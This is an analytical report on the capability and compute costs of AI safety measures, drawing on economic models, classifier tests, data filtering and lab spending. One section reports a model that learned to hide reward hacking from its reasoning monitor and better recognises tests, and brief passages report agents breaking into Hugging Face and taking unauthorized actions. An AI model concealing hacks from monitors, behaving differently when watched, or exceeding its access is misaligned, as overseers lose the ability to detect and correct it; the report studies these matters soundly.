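The provider bears none of these costs directly, but it invests in safety because it expects firms to pay more for a safer model. It may still invest less than the firms would collectively be willing to pay for, because they keep part of the benefit in negotiations. Having more firms gives the provider more reason to invest, since one round of training serves them all, but competition also reduces each firm's profits and safety spending. An extra firm can lower total safety investment when there are few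 firms, but tends to raise it when there are many.

None of this changes the provider's curve, because each piece of safety data costs the same however many customers want it. But the customers' options do improve. If an agency needs 100 units of data and the provider's training is worth 50, the agency has to gather only the other 50. Tsoy's model therefore supports the claim that expected demand leads to more investment, but not the claim that investment leads to a cheaper method. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI model less useful, so a frontier lab can't use it to estimate how much capability it would have to give up.

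### Investors who expect safety to be expensive

How much outside money a lab can raise depends on the profits investors expect it to make. If investors come to expect higher safety costs, they will lower their valuation of the lab. It then has to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same sum, or make do with less money and fewer chips.

The effect of a safety cost depends heavily on how long investors expect it to last, as it did with Lucas's tax credit. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a cost of $1 billion a year forever, starting next year, lowers a company's value by $10 billion. A one-time cost of $1 billion next year lowers it by about $0.9 billion, even though the company spends the same amount on safety that year in both cases.

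The investors' believed curve moves first. If they then withhold money, the lab has fewer resources, but the terms on which it can exchange capability for safety may be unchanged. Suppose the invented lab from the start of this report has 80 units of compute instead of 100. With 10 units on safety, it still has an 8 percent accident chance, but its pace is 84 rather than 95. The pace it loses by spending those 10 units on safety also grows from about 5 points to nearly 6, because they are now a larger share of its compute. Comparing it with another lab that also has 80 units would show that the curve has not shifted, though an outsider could easily think it had.

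A lab may also lose funding because investors overestimate how much safety spending is needed, for example if they think halving the chance of an accident takes 20 units when it takes 10. On the other hand, investors who fear lawsuits or a ban after an accident might put more money into a lab that they expect to spend heavily on safety. These arguments come from ordinary finance, and they don't establish how large either effect is for AI labs.

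### Rivals who may not wait

What a lab expects its rivals to do affects how much it loses by delaying a release. In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, a lab that spends on safety falls behind one that doesn't. Ozzie Gooen describes the same concern in *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* as the usual objection to compute-heavy safeguards.

Suppose a lab is considering three more months of testing. It might expect to lose 2 percent of its customers by waiting if it thinks its rivals will test for just as long, and 10 percent if it thinks they will release at once. The tests need the same staff and compute in both cases and remove the same amount of risk. The lab's expectations change only the payoff from its choice, as in race models where labs respond to one another while the trade-off stays fixed.

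Rivals' conduct can still affect the curve indirectly. If toolmakers expect all the large labs to adopt a safeguard, they can expect a bigger market for it, and the safeguard may become cheaper. The shift then comes from the toolmakers' research, and it would occur even if the labs didn't compete.

### Rules that developers see coming

Some safeguards take far fewer resources to include from the start than to add later. Suppose that detailed logs of everything an AI agent does use 2 percent of a lab's compute if engineers design the system around them, and 6 percent if they add them to a finished system. A law that may pass would require the logs in two years. If the lab builds them in now, it will use 2 percent whether or not the law passes. If it waits, it will use 6 percent only if the law passes. Leaving aside any other benefit of the logs, the lab can expect to use less compute by building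 early if it thinks the chance of the law is above one in three.

If the lab puts the chance that the law passes at 50 percent, it builds early and loses 2 percent when the law takes effect. If a change of government leads it to lower its estimate to 25 percent, it waits, and it loses 6 percent if the law passes. The lab's actual trade-off curve on the day the law takes effect therefore depends on what it expected two years earlier. A sceptic could fairly reply that both designs were available at the start, so over the whole two years the lab was choosing between fixed options. The two descriptions are compatible, but an analyst has to specify the date from which he or she is measuring the options.

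Expected rules can also reduce safety effort. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a general-purpose developer that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. They agree beforehand how to share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table applies the paper's formulas to an equal split of the revenue.

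| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Safety added by the specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

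With no rule, final safety is 0.50. Requiring the specialist to reach 0.40 lowers final safety, even though the product was already safer than the rule requires. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 even without help, so it adds no safety and still receives half the revenue. When revenue is split equally, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers final safety in this way. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone will reduce safety.

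Stronger rules on both companies have the opposite effect. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did with no rule. They would have liked to promise each other this much effort, but they needed the rule to make the promise believable, because without it the specialist would have gained by doing less when its turn came.

The specialist's options have changed even though the technology of safety hasn't, since the cost formulas are the same in every row. Raising a model from 0.25 to 0.49 costs the specialist about 0.06, while raising it from zero to 0.49 costs about 0.24, four times as much. By acting on what it expects the specialist to do, the developer has made the specialist's real curve worse.

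Tsoy's model doesn't produce this result. In it, a minimum standard for the firms changes nothing if they would have met it anyway, and a stricter one never lowers investment, though it may reduce profits so far that firms give up on the AI model. Tsoy attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably contributes. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after training the AI model, so it earns less if it has neglected safety, whereas the developer in Laufer and colleagues' model has already secured its share. Knowing which kind of contract AI companies sign would help predict whether a weak rule would backfire in practice.

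### A forecast that makes itself true

Expected demand could also leave an industry with two possible outcomes. Suppose a monitoring safeguard takes 20 percent of a lab's compute, and the lab will allow at most 15 percent. Toolmakers have to decide this year how much research to do on the safeguard.

If the toolmakers expect little demand for the safeguard, they make only a few easy improvements and its cost falls to 18 percent, so the lab refuses it. If they expect a lot of demand, they fund a proper research programme and the cost falls to 12 percent, so the lab adopts it. In both cases the toolmakers' expectation turns out to be correct. The lab's budget and the underlying science are the same, but its actual trade-off curve is different.

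This works only if the lab's limit lies between the two costs.

| Most the lab will pay | Toolmakers expect little demand, cost falls to 18% | Toolmakers expect much demand, cost falls to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Lab refuses, as expected | Lab refuses, and the toolmakers lose money |
| 15% | Lab refuses, as expected | Lab adopts, as expected |
| 19% | Lab adopts, and the toolmakers have missed a chance | Lab adopts, as expected |

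Expectations don't change the decision of a lab with a limit of 10 percent, which refuses either way, or one with a limit of 19 percent, which adopts either way. They also matter only if the research is productive enough. If even a large programme could lower the cost only to 16 percent, the lab with a limit of 15 percent would refuse, and optimistic toolmakers would soon learn they were wrong.

An analyst who arrives after the pessimistic outcome will measure a cost of 18 percent, see that the lab refuses to pay it, and conclude that the safeguard is too expensive. The measurement is correct, but it could be a badly wrong forecast of what would happen if the lab had promised in advance to buy the safeguard at 15 percent or less, because a believable promise might have been enough to start the research. A government could also pay 3 points of the cost temporarily, and the lab would then adopt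 the safeguard at 18 percent. If toolmakers expected the lab to keep buying, they could bring the cost down to 12 percent, and the lab would no longer need the subsidy.

The same reasoning suggests that pessimism about safety spending could keep safeguards expensive. Toolmakers who keep hearing that labs will never pay for safeguards have little reason to develop cheap ones. But the example assumes that research responds strongly to expected demand, which is the point in dispute.

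### A tax that depends on capability

In Owen Cotton-Barratt's rival account of safety tax functions, the required tax varies with capability alone. It usually peaks in the middle of a technology's development, because developers then have to do safety research as well as implement safeguards. The tax is lower earlier because weak systems can't do much harm, and lower later because people only have to keep applying what they know. A technology could also have several peaks, or none if people finished the safety research early.

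Each level of acceptable risk has its own curve. If people understand a danger well and can reduce it with spare parts or backup systems, the curves lie close together, and being much safer costs only a little more. If they don't know how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI, the curves lie far apart.

Cotton-Barratt expects the required safety tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superhuman. One reason is that AI will by then be doing much of the research, and it may get good at capability research before safety research because progress in capability is easier to score. That would raise the required tax, while getting good at safety research first would lower it.

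On this account, the required tax can shift a lot without expectations causing the change. Suppose the tax is 5 percent for models that assist researchers, 40 percent for models that outperform them, and 10 percent for a mature technology. A lab that moved from the first kind of model to the second would see its tax rise eightfold. Investors might become pessimistic about safety costs at the same time, but they would only be reacting to the change. Similarly, the monitoring safeguard might fall from 20 to 12 percent of compute because more capable models had helped to build it. The optimistic toolmakers would then have predicted the fall correctly without causing it.

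The two accounts are hardest to separate when labs choose which research to automate first. A lab that expects strict rules might put its best AI researchers to work on safeguards, and the tax would then fall because of both technology and expectations. The claim that capability alone sets the tax assumes that labs would have automated research in the same order whatever they expected. It is also possible that capability sets the general course of the tax and expectations raise or lower it by a few points. To tell these views apart, it is useful to compare cases with the same capability but different expectations.

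### Findings that would refute the expectations view

The view predicts that when people come to expect more demand for a safeguard, or a rule that requires it, the safeguard will become cheaper than technical progress alone would have made it. It also predicts that expectations of weak demand will keep it expensive. Its supporters have to state in advance how long this should take. If they may always ask for another few years, as Friedman's couple of decades would allow, no result could count against them. With a limit of, say, two years, three findings would:

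1. Expected demand for a safeguard rises sharply, and two years later its cost has fallen no faster than before. The comparison has to hold the level of protection, the capability of the model and the lab's resources constant. A single failure might be bad luck in research, but the same result for most of the safeguards that people had expected to need would be hard to explain away.

2. Costs regularly change before expectations do. If the compute needed for monitoring falls in spring, and toolmakers, labs and investors revise their forecasts only in summer, the forecasts can't have caused the fall. The researchers who did the work might have expected demand earlier than everyone else, so this test needs a record of what they believed when they began.

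3. Safeguards with very different prospects become cheaper at the same rate. Suppose one safeguard will soon be compulsory and a technically similar one has no expected buyers. If the compute needed for each falls by a third as models improve, capability explains the change and expectations add nothing.

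## How to measure what a safety measure costs in capability

To test whether the trade-off curve has moved, researchers need to know how much a safety measure reduces capability on at least two dates. They can find this by comparing a model that has the measure with the same model without it. Capability here means what a finished model can do for its users, so the loss includes lower scores on standard tests (benchmarks), extra compute, harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, and slower answers. Delays to a release and staff moved from other work count as developers' spending instead.

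### Comparing a model with and without the measure

The two versions have to be alike in everything else. If a lab compared this year's model, which has a new safeguard, with last year's model, which doesn't, a year of general progress could hide a large loss. *SAVeR²* (2026), which deals with safety training for reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer), gives an exact definition for test scores. If *J*₀ is a model's reasoning score before safety training and *J* is its score afterwards, the change is

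Δ = *J* − *J*₀.

If Δ is negative, its size is the safety tax, so a model whose score falls from 80 to 74 has a tax of 6 points. If Δ is zero or positive, there is no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training inevitably causes, which would rule out a tax of zero before any measurement.

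Small losses in capability are hard to detect. On a test with 200 questions, a model that gets about 80 percent right could easily score 3 points higher or lower by luck. A loss of 1 point means little unless researchers use many more questions or repeat the test several times. Asking the same questions of the model with and without the safety measure also helps.

Test scores can completely miss a safety measure's drawbacks. Many labs screen conversations with a classifier, usually a separate, smaller model that estimates whether a request or an answer is harmful. The main model stays the same, so its scores don't change as long as the classifier lets the test questions through. But the classifier uses compute on every request and blocks some harmless ones. All customers share the cost of the compute, while wrong refusals mostly affect people like biologists, whose ordinary questions can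 look dangerous. Reporting the two separately is best, because combining them requires judging how bad a wrong refusal is.

### Why a lower cost can mean less protection

A smaller loss of capability doesn't show that the trade-off has improved if the measure also protects less. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models screened biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected only one harmless sequence, because of invalid characters, but it let every toxin through. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to process 82.8 percent of the toxins and 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 percent and 6.6 percent. The margins of error for the toxins overlap, so Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 gave roughly similar protection, but Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences. The comparison of protection is only approximate, because a model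 can refuse to process a sequence without having recognised it as a toxin.

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem when a chocolate bar shrinks from 100 grams to 80 and its price falls from $2.00 to $1.80. The bar is 10 percent cheaper, but each gram costs 12.5 percent more. Statisticians try to compare prices at constant quality, and researchers can likewise compare the capability lost to safeguards at a constant level of protection.

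Suppose a lab has one monitor in January 2025 and can choose between three sizes of a newer monitor in January 2026. It adjusts each of the four monitors to refuse one harmless request in a thousand, and tests them all on 100 attacks collected in 2025 and 100 collected in 2026. All the figures are invented.

| Monitor | Extra compute | 2025 attacks stopped | 2026 attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
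| 2025 | 10% | 95 | 70 |
| 2026, small | 4% | 85 | 80 |
| 2026, medium | 7% | 95 | 88 |
| 2026, large | 11% | 98 | 95 |

If the lab buys the small monitor, its accounts will show that the cost of monitoring has fallen by 60 percent. But the small monitor stops fewer of the 2025 attacks than the old one did. The medium monitor stops as many as the old one, so at constant quality the cost has fallen by 30 percent.

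The lab's trade-off curve has become slightly worse even though monitors have become better, because the curve is about the chance of an accident and attackers have improved too. To stop 95 of every 100 attacks it now faces, the lab needs the large monitor, which uses 10 percent more compute than the old one did. This conclusion assumes that attacks are as frequent as before and that each would do as much harm. If the lab's models have become more capable, a missed attack might do more harm.

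Researchers can't always adjust a new safeguard to match the old level of protection exactly. If the new safeguard reduces capability less and protects better, they can still conclude that the old level of protection now requires a smaller loss of capability, because the new safeguard provides at least that much protection. If it reduces capability less but also protects less, they need more tests before they can conclude anything.

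### Safety training

Early measurements suggested that safety measures reduce capability less in larger models. In 2021, Askell and colleagues gave models a long prompt with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. The prompt lowered the smaller models' scores on coding tests but raised those of the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported that training on people's ratings lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text.

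Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar comparison in 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After this training, small models did worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on language tests without worked examples, and about as well as before on tests with them.

The same researchers trained the large and small models at about the same time, so expectations about safety spending can't easily explain why the larger models lost less capability. The results support the view that technology shifts the trade-off. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the training was also meant to make the models more helpful and the researchers didn't hold the level of protection constant across model sizes.

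Safety training can still greatly reduce a large model's capability. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested it on reasoning models that had become less safe while learning to reason. Training on a set of safety examples called DirectRefusal reduced reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points for a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and by 14.64 points for a model called LIMO. Another set, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety. These results don't show that SafeChain preserves more accuracy at the same level of safety, because less training on DirectRefusal might also have reduced accuracy less.

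A later method comes closer to comparing capability at equal levels of safety. Safety examples usually come from people or another model, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that they harm reasoning because they differ from the way the trained model normally reasons. The method rewrites the examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary training on the original examples, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent with DirectRefusal and by 21.2 percent with a set called R1-ACT, and the models stayed as safe. Models also lost more reasoning ability when the examples differed more from their own output, which fits the explanation.

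These percentages don't measure how much of the tax is left, because their baseline is the model after ordinary safety training, not the model before any safety training. Suppose a model scores 60 before safety training and 45 after ordinary safety training. If the 30.2 percent is a relative gain, rewriting the examples raises the score to about 58.6, and the tax falls from 15 points to 1.4. If ordinary training had left the model at 40, the same gain would raise it only to about 52, and the tax would still be about 8 points.

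### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

The most useful series of measurements concerns Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) screened requests with one classifier and answers with another. In automated tests using kinds of attacks that the classifiers had not trained on, the model refused more than 95 percent of attacks, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. The classifiers raised the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points.

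People also spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a guarded model, and none of them found a method that worked on all ten test questions. But that model used earlier classifiers, which refused far more requests. This result shouldn't be combined with the 23.7 percent and 0.38 points, because those were measured on a different version.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems. The first had separate classifiers for requests and answers, as before. The second used a single classifier that read each answer together with the request. The third added an initial classifier that used less compute, screened every conversation and passed only about 10 percent on to the main classifier. The fourth replaced the initial classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. The model computes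 that activity anyway, so the probe adds hardly any compute.

People then tried to break each system. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Requests refused |
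|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The second and third systems are the closest match. Both guarded Claude Opus 4, and attackers found serious vulnerabilities in them at almost the same rate, but the third used 81 percent less compute. The match isn't perfect, because the questions and the payments to attackers changed between the tests. The third system also gave less protection by another measure, since attackers needed less time to find a vulnerability in it, 33 hours on average.

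The last system used 96.5 percent less compute than the first and had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities. The evidence that it protects better is modest, because attackers found only one vulnerability. If it had been no better than the first system, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. But the compute needed for equal protection could have fallen even if protection didn't improve. A cautious upper limit for the last system's rate is about 24 per million, or 28 percent above the first system's rate, and a difference of that size seems unlikely to explain so large a reduction in compute. A more serious worry is that the two systems guarded different models, and that the questions changed here too.

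Wrong refusals have improved much less. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The first, from the 2025 paper, is the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, while the second is the share of all requests that the new system flagged. In the 2026 comparison, refusals fell by only about a third from the first system to the last, and the last refused more than the two in between.

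Anthropic also reports that extra compute fell from 23.7 percent to roughly 1 percent. The second figure is for requests to Claude Opus 4. Such percentages depend on the main model as well as the classifier. A classifier that uses 2 units of compute per answer adds 10 percent to a model that uses 20 units, but only 5 percent to one that uses 40. A lab could therefore halve the percentage by switching to a larger model, without improving its classifier. The figures in the table are more informative because they compare the systems with one another.

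Gan's model of a frontier lab, in which 45 percent of compute goes to serving customers and 50 percent to capability research, gives a rough estimate of how much these overheads would slow improvement. If the lab screens all requests at an overhead of 23.7 percent, serves as many customers as before and takes the extra compute from capability research, improvement will slow by about 11 percent. At an overhead of 1 percent, it will slow by less than half a percent.

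Probes use so little compute that it is hardly a reason to leave them out. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost, while a probe adds only its own small calculation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for one medium-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But Google found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, so a test that used only short requests would exaggerate how much a lab could save without losing protection.

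In June 2026, Anthropic released a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5, with stricter classifiers. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic expected fewer than 5 percent of sessions to be passed to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, but users soon reported many false alarms, including one caused by standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that at first even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. It attributes the strictness to the model's hacking ability, the same ability that had led Anthropic to withhold an earlier model from the public.

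The 5 percent can't be compared directly with the 0.05 percent because it counts sessions rather than single requests and covers hacking as well as biology and chemistry. Users also still get an answer, though from a weaker model. Even so, the case of Fable 5 resembles that of the invented lab that needed the large monitor. Classifiers had become much cheaper to run, but a more dangerous model needed stricter ones. *θ* represents this effect in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

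Fable 5 also had a safeguard that outsiders couldn't have measured properly. When users asked for help developing advanced AI models, the safeguard made the answers worse without any notice. Anyone who tested the model on such questions would have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a lack of ability. After protests, Anthropic made the safeguard visible.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer form of monitoring, in which a short instruction after each answer prompts Claude to assess the conversation. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

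Self-assessment uses less compute than the stronger classifier but provides less protection, because it misses about a fifth of what that classifier finds. Anthropic uses it as an additional layer, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The compute figure also leaves out the work of dealing with false alarms. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 wrong ones.

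### Filtering the training data

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of a model's training data. Filtering doesn't increase the compute needed for each answer, but the model may lose useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted up to 305 million tokens of further training meant to restore it. Besides the expense of filtering, the paper lists several possible drawbacks, including filtering errors, lower data quality and the difficulty of judging text in many languages. To measure these drawbacks, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the filter and test both on harmless subjects close to the dangerous one, such as ordinary biology.

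How much capability a model loses depends on how precise the filter is. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens, because dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Suppose 50 documents of 1,000 tokens each contain 100 dangerous tokens per document. A filter that removes whole documents discards 45,000 harmless tokens along with the 5,000 dangerous ones. A perfect token filter would discard only the 5,000. Both remove the same dangerous material, so any difference between the resulting models on harmless subjects would be a difference in capability lost for the same protection.

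In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published a comparison of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with and without safety measures. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, and a developer can do little to monitor how people use a model after such a release. The company therefore removed hacking material from part of the training text and from the tasks used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but kept general coding material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81 percent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The predecessor had scored 33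 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Filtering lowered the new model's score by 9.5 points, which doubled the share of the test that it failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the filtered model is still far better at hacking than the old one. Its score is 48 points higher, and without filtering the rise would have been 57.5 points, so filtering removed about a sixth of it. Someone who compared only the old model with the filtered one might think that filtering had failed, and someone who compared only the filtered and unfiltered versions might think that Moonshot's models had become safer.

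Moonshot intended to reduce the model's hacking ability, so the 9.5-point drop is mainly a gain in protection rather than a safety tax. The tax is whatever the model lost elsewhere, for example in general coding or in helping companies find flaws in their own software. Moonshot says it preserved the model's general coding skills. Comparing the two versions on ordinary programming tasks would show how well it did so.

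### Training that hid the problem

Some safety measures seem to protect well with little loss of capability because they interfere with how researchers measure protection. Models in training sometimes earn a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking. Google analysed a small training run, which it didn't use for any product, to see what happens to such shortcuts when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning.

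Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model of that name. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

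Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26 percent rise in those features. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. A lab that counted only the suspicious words would have reported a 61 percent improvement for almost no compute, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

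Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Hacking terms stayed about as frequent throughout that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused their decline in the other run. Comparing the two runs correctly identified the pressure's effect on the wording, but researchers also had to examine the solutions to find out whether the model had become safer.

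According to thezvi's review, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors so that their written reasoning remains useful for detecting misconduct. The review adds that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise when someone is testing it. It is unclear how this affects Argon's test results, which makes it harder to compare protection between Argon and those models.

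### Which costs have fallen

The strongest evidence that a safety measure can take fewer resources for equal protection is the 96.5 percent drop in compute for classifiers against weapons-related requests. That drop leaves a lot of room for error, even if attackers' luck and changes between tests make the newest system look better than it is. Wrong refusals by these classifiers have fallen too, but by about a third, not 87 percent. The loss of reasoning ability from safety training has also fallen compared with ordinary training on the same examples, though the size of the remaining loss is unknown. For filtering, Moonshot's figures come from a single date, so they can't show a trend. The experience with Fable 5 suggests that the capability lost to keep the actual risk constant may even have risen for the most capable models.

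The drop in the compute these classifiers need is evidence against a fixed trade-off, at least for that safeguard. It doesn't show that expectations caused the drop, because the measurements would be the same if something else had. Cunningham and colleagues write that the 2025 system's compute requirements and refusals limited its practical use. Anthropic may have looked for a more efficient method because it expected to screen far more conversations. But a threefold saving in compute came from an updated version of the compute-heavy classifier and more efficient software, and Anthropic might have made those improvements anyway.

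## How to measure what developers spend on safety

Developers give up more for safety than the capability a finished model loses to its safeguards. They also do safety research, move staff to it, hold models back and lose sales. An analyst needs spending figures to tell whether a lab has chosen more safety or its options have changed. But an analyst can't locate the trade-off curve from these figures alone, because a lab can spend more on safety while its options stay the same.

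### Four measures

The share of compute that goes to safety is the measure closest to the choice that the invented lab faced. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed publishing this share regularly. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the week to July 13–20. Gan adds that the estimate relies on best-effort labels.

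The 6 percent is a share of research compute only. If research took 60 percent of Anthropic's total compute, safety research would have taken 3.6 percent of the total. The figure also leaves out the compute needed to run safeguards, which can be larger than the amount used for safety research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is absorbing that overhead instead of charging customers for it. If a lab used 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, and monitoring added a 20 percent overhead to all of that work, monitoring would need another 9 percent of the total.

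Counting staff captures work that needs little compute, such as fixing security flaws or planning for emergencies. But it treats a new graduate and a team leader alike, and it leaves out the growing share of work done by AI agents. According to Soni, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A lab could move 100 people to safety work while taking thousands of agents off it, and only the compute figures would show the loss of agents.

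A developer can easily announce that safety work delayed a model, but outsiders have trouble checking how much time was lost because they rarely know the original schedule. The amount of progress lost in a week of delay also changes. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that in autumn 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, a six-week delay in autumn 2026 lost as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. Readers can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

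Revenue forgone measures a release delay in dollars, but to calculate it you have to estimate what the lab would have earned without the delay. Suppose a lab releases a model four months late, and the model would have brought in $200 million a month. The lab forgoes $800 million in sales of the new model, but if customers meanwhile pay $150 million a month for an older model that they would otherwise have dropped, its net loss is only $200 million. The loss is smaller if the lab used chips left idle by the delay for something else, and larger if some customers left for good.

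An analyst shouldn't add the four measures together, because they can overlap. If a lab postpones a training run and assigns the waiting staff and chips to safety research, the total would count those staff and chips twice.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The team responsible never received the compute it had been led to expect. Fortune (2024) reported in May that OpenAI's leaders had declined the team's requests for compute, which held up its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, Fortune (2024) described an exodus of OpenAI researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Recording the pledged 20 percent as safety spending would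 have been badly wrong, and tracking the compute that the team requested and received would have revealed the problem much earlier.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the 20 percent figure would soon have been misleading, because it referred to the compute secured by mid-2023. If a lab has 100 units of compute, promises 20 to safety, and then doubles its total every year, it will have 800 units after three years, and the promised 20 will be 2.5 percent of the total.

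OpenAI's next large commitments followed the events of July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training. thezvi quotes an interview in which chief executive Sam Altman said "We've shifted a lot of compute". According to the interview, training of the upcoming model Astra had stopped for two weeks, and a larger run for a future model was still on hold. Abdullahi noted in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that OpenAI had given no date for resuming its largest run of reinforcement learning, so the two weeks are only part of the time lost.

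In September, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10 percent of compute had moved to safety. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent, because Chen described an increase and Anthropic reported a total share. If OpenAI had already been spending 5 percent on safety, its new share would be 10 to 15 percent. Comparing the companies also requires knowing whether both count monitoring, and whether their percentages are of research compute or all compute.

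A second pause was shorter and broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On September 28, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The two overlapped but belong under different measures, because the halted rollout cost OpenAI sales and the pause in training delayed later models.

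### Anthropic's measures of November 30, 2026

Anthropic had earlier stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and paused some tests of hacking ability, after its own agents took unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a larger set of measures in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The fullest account of the terms is by Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*:

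- Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and serving models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.
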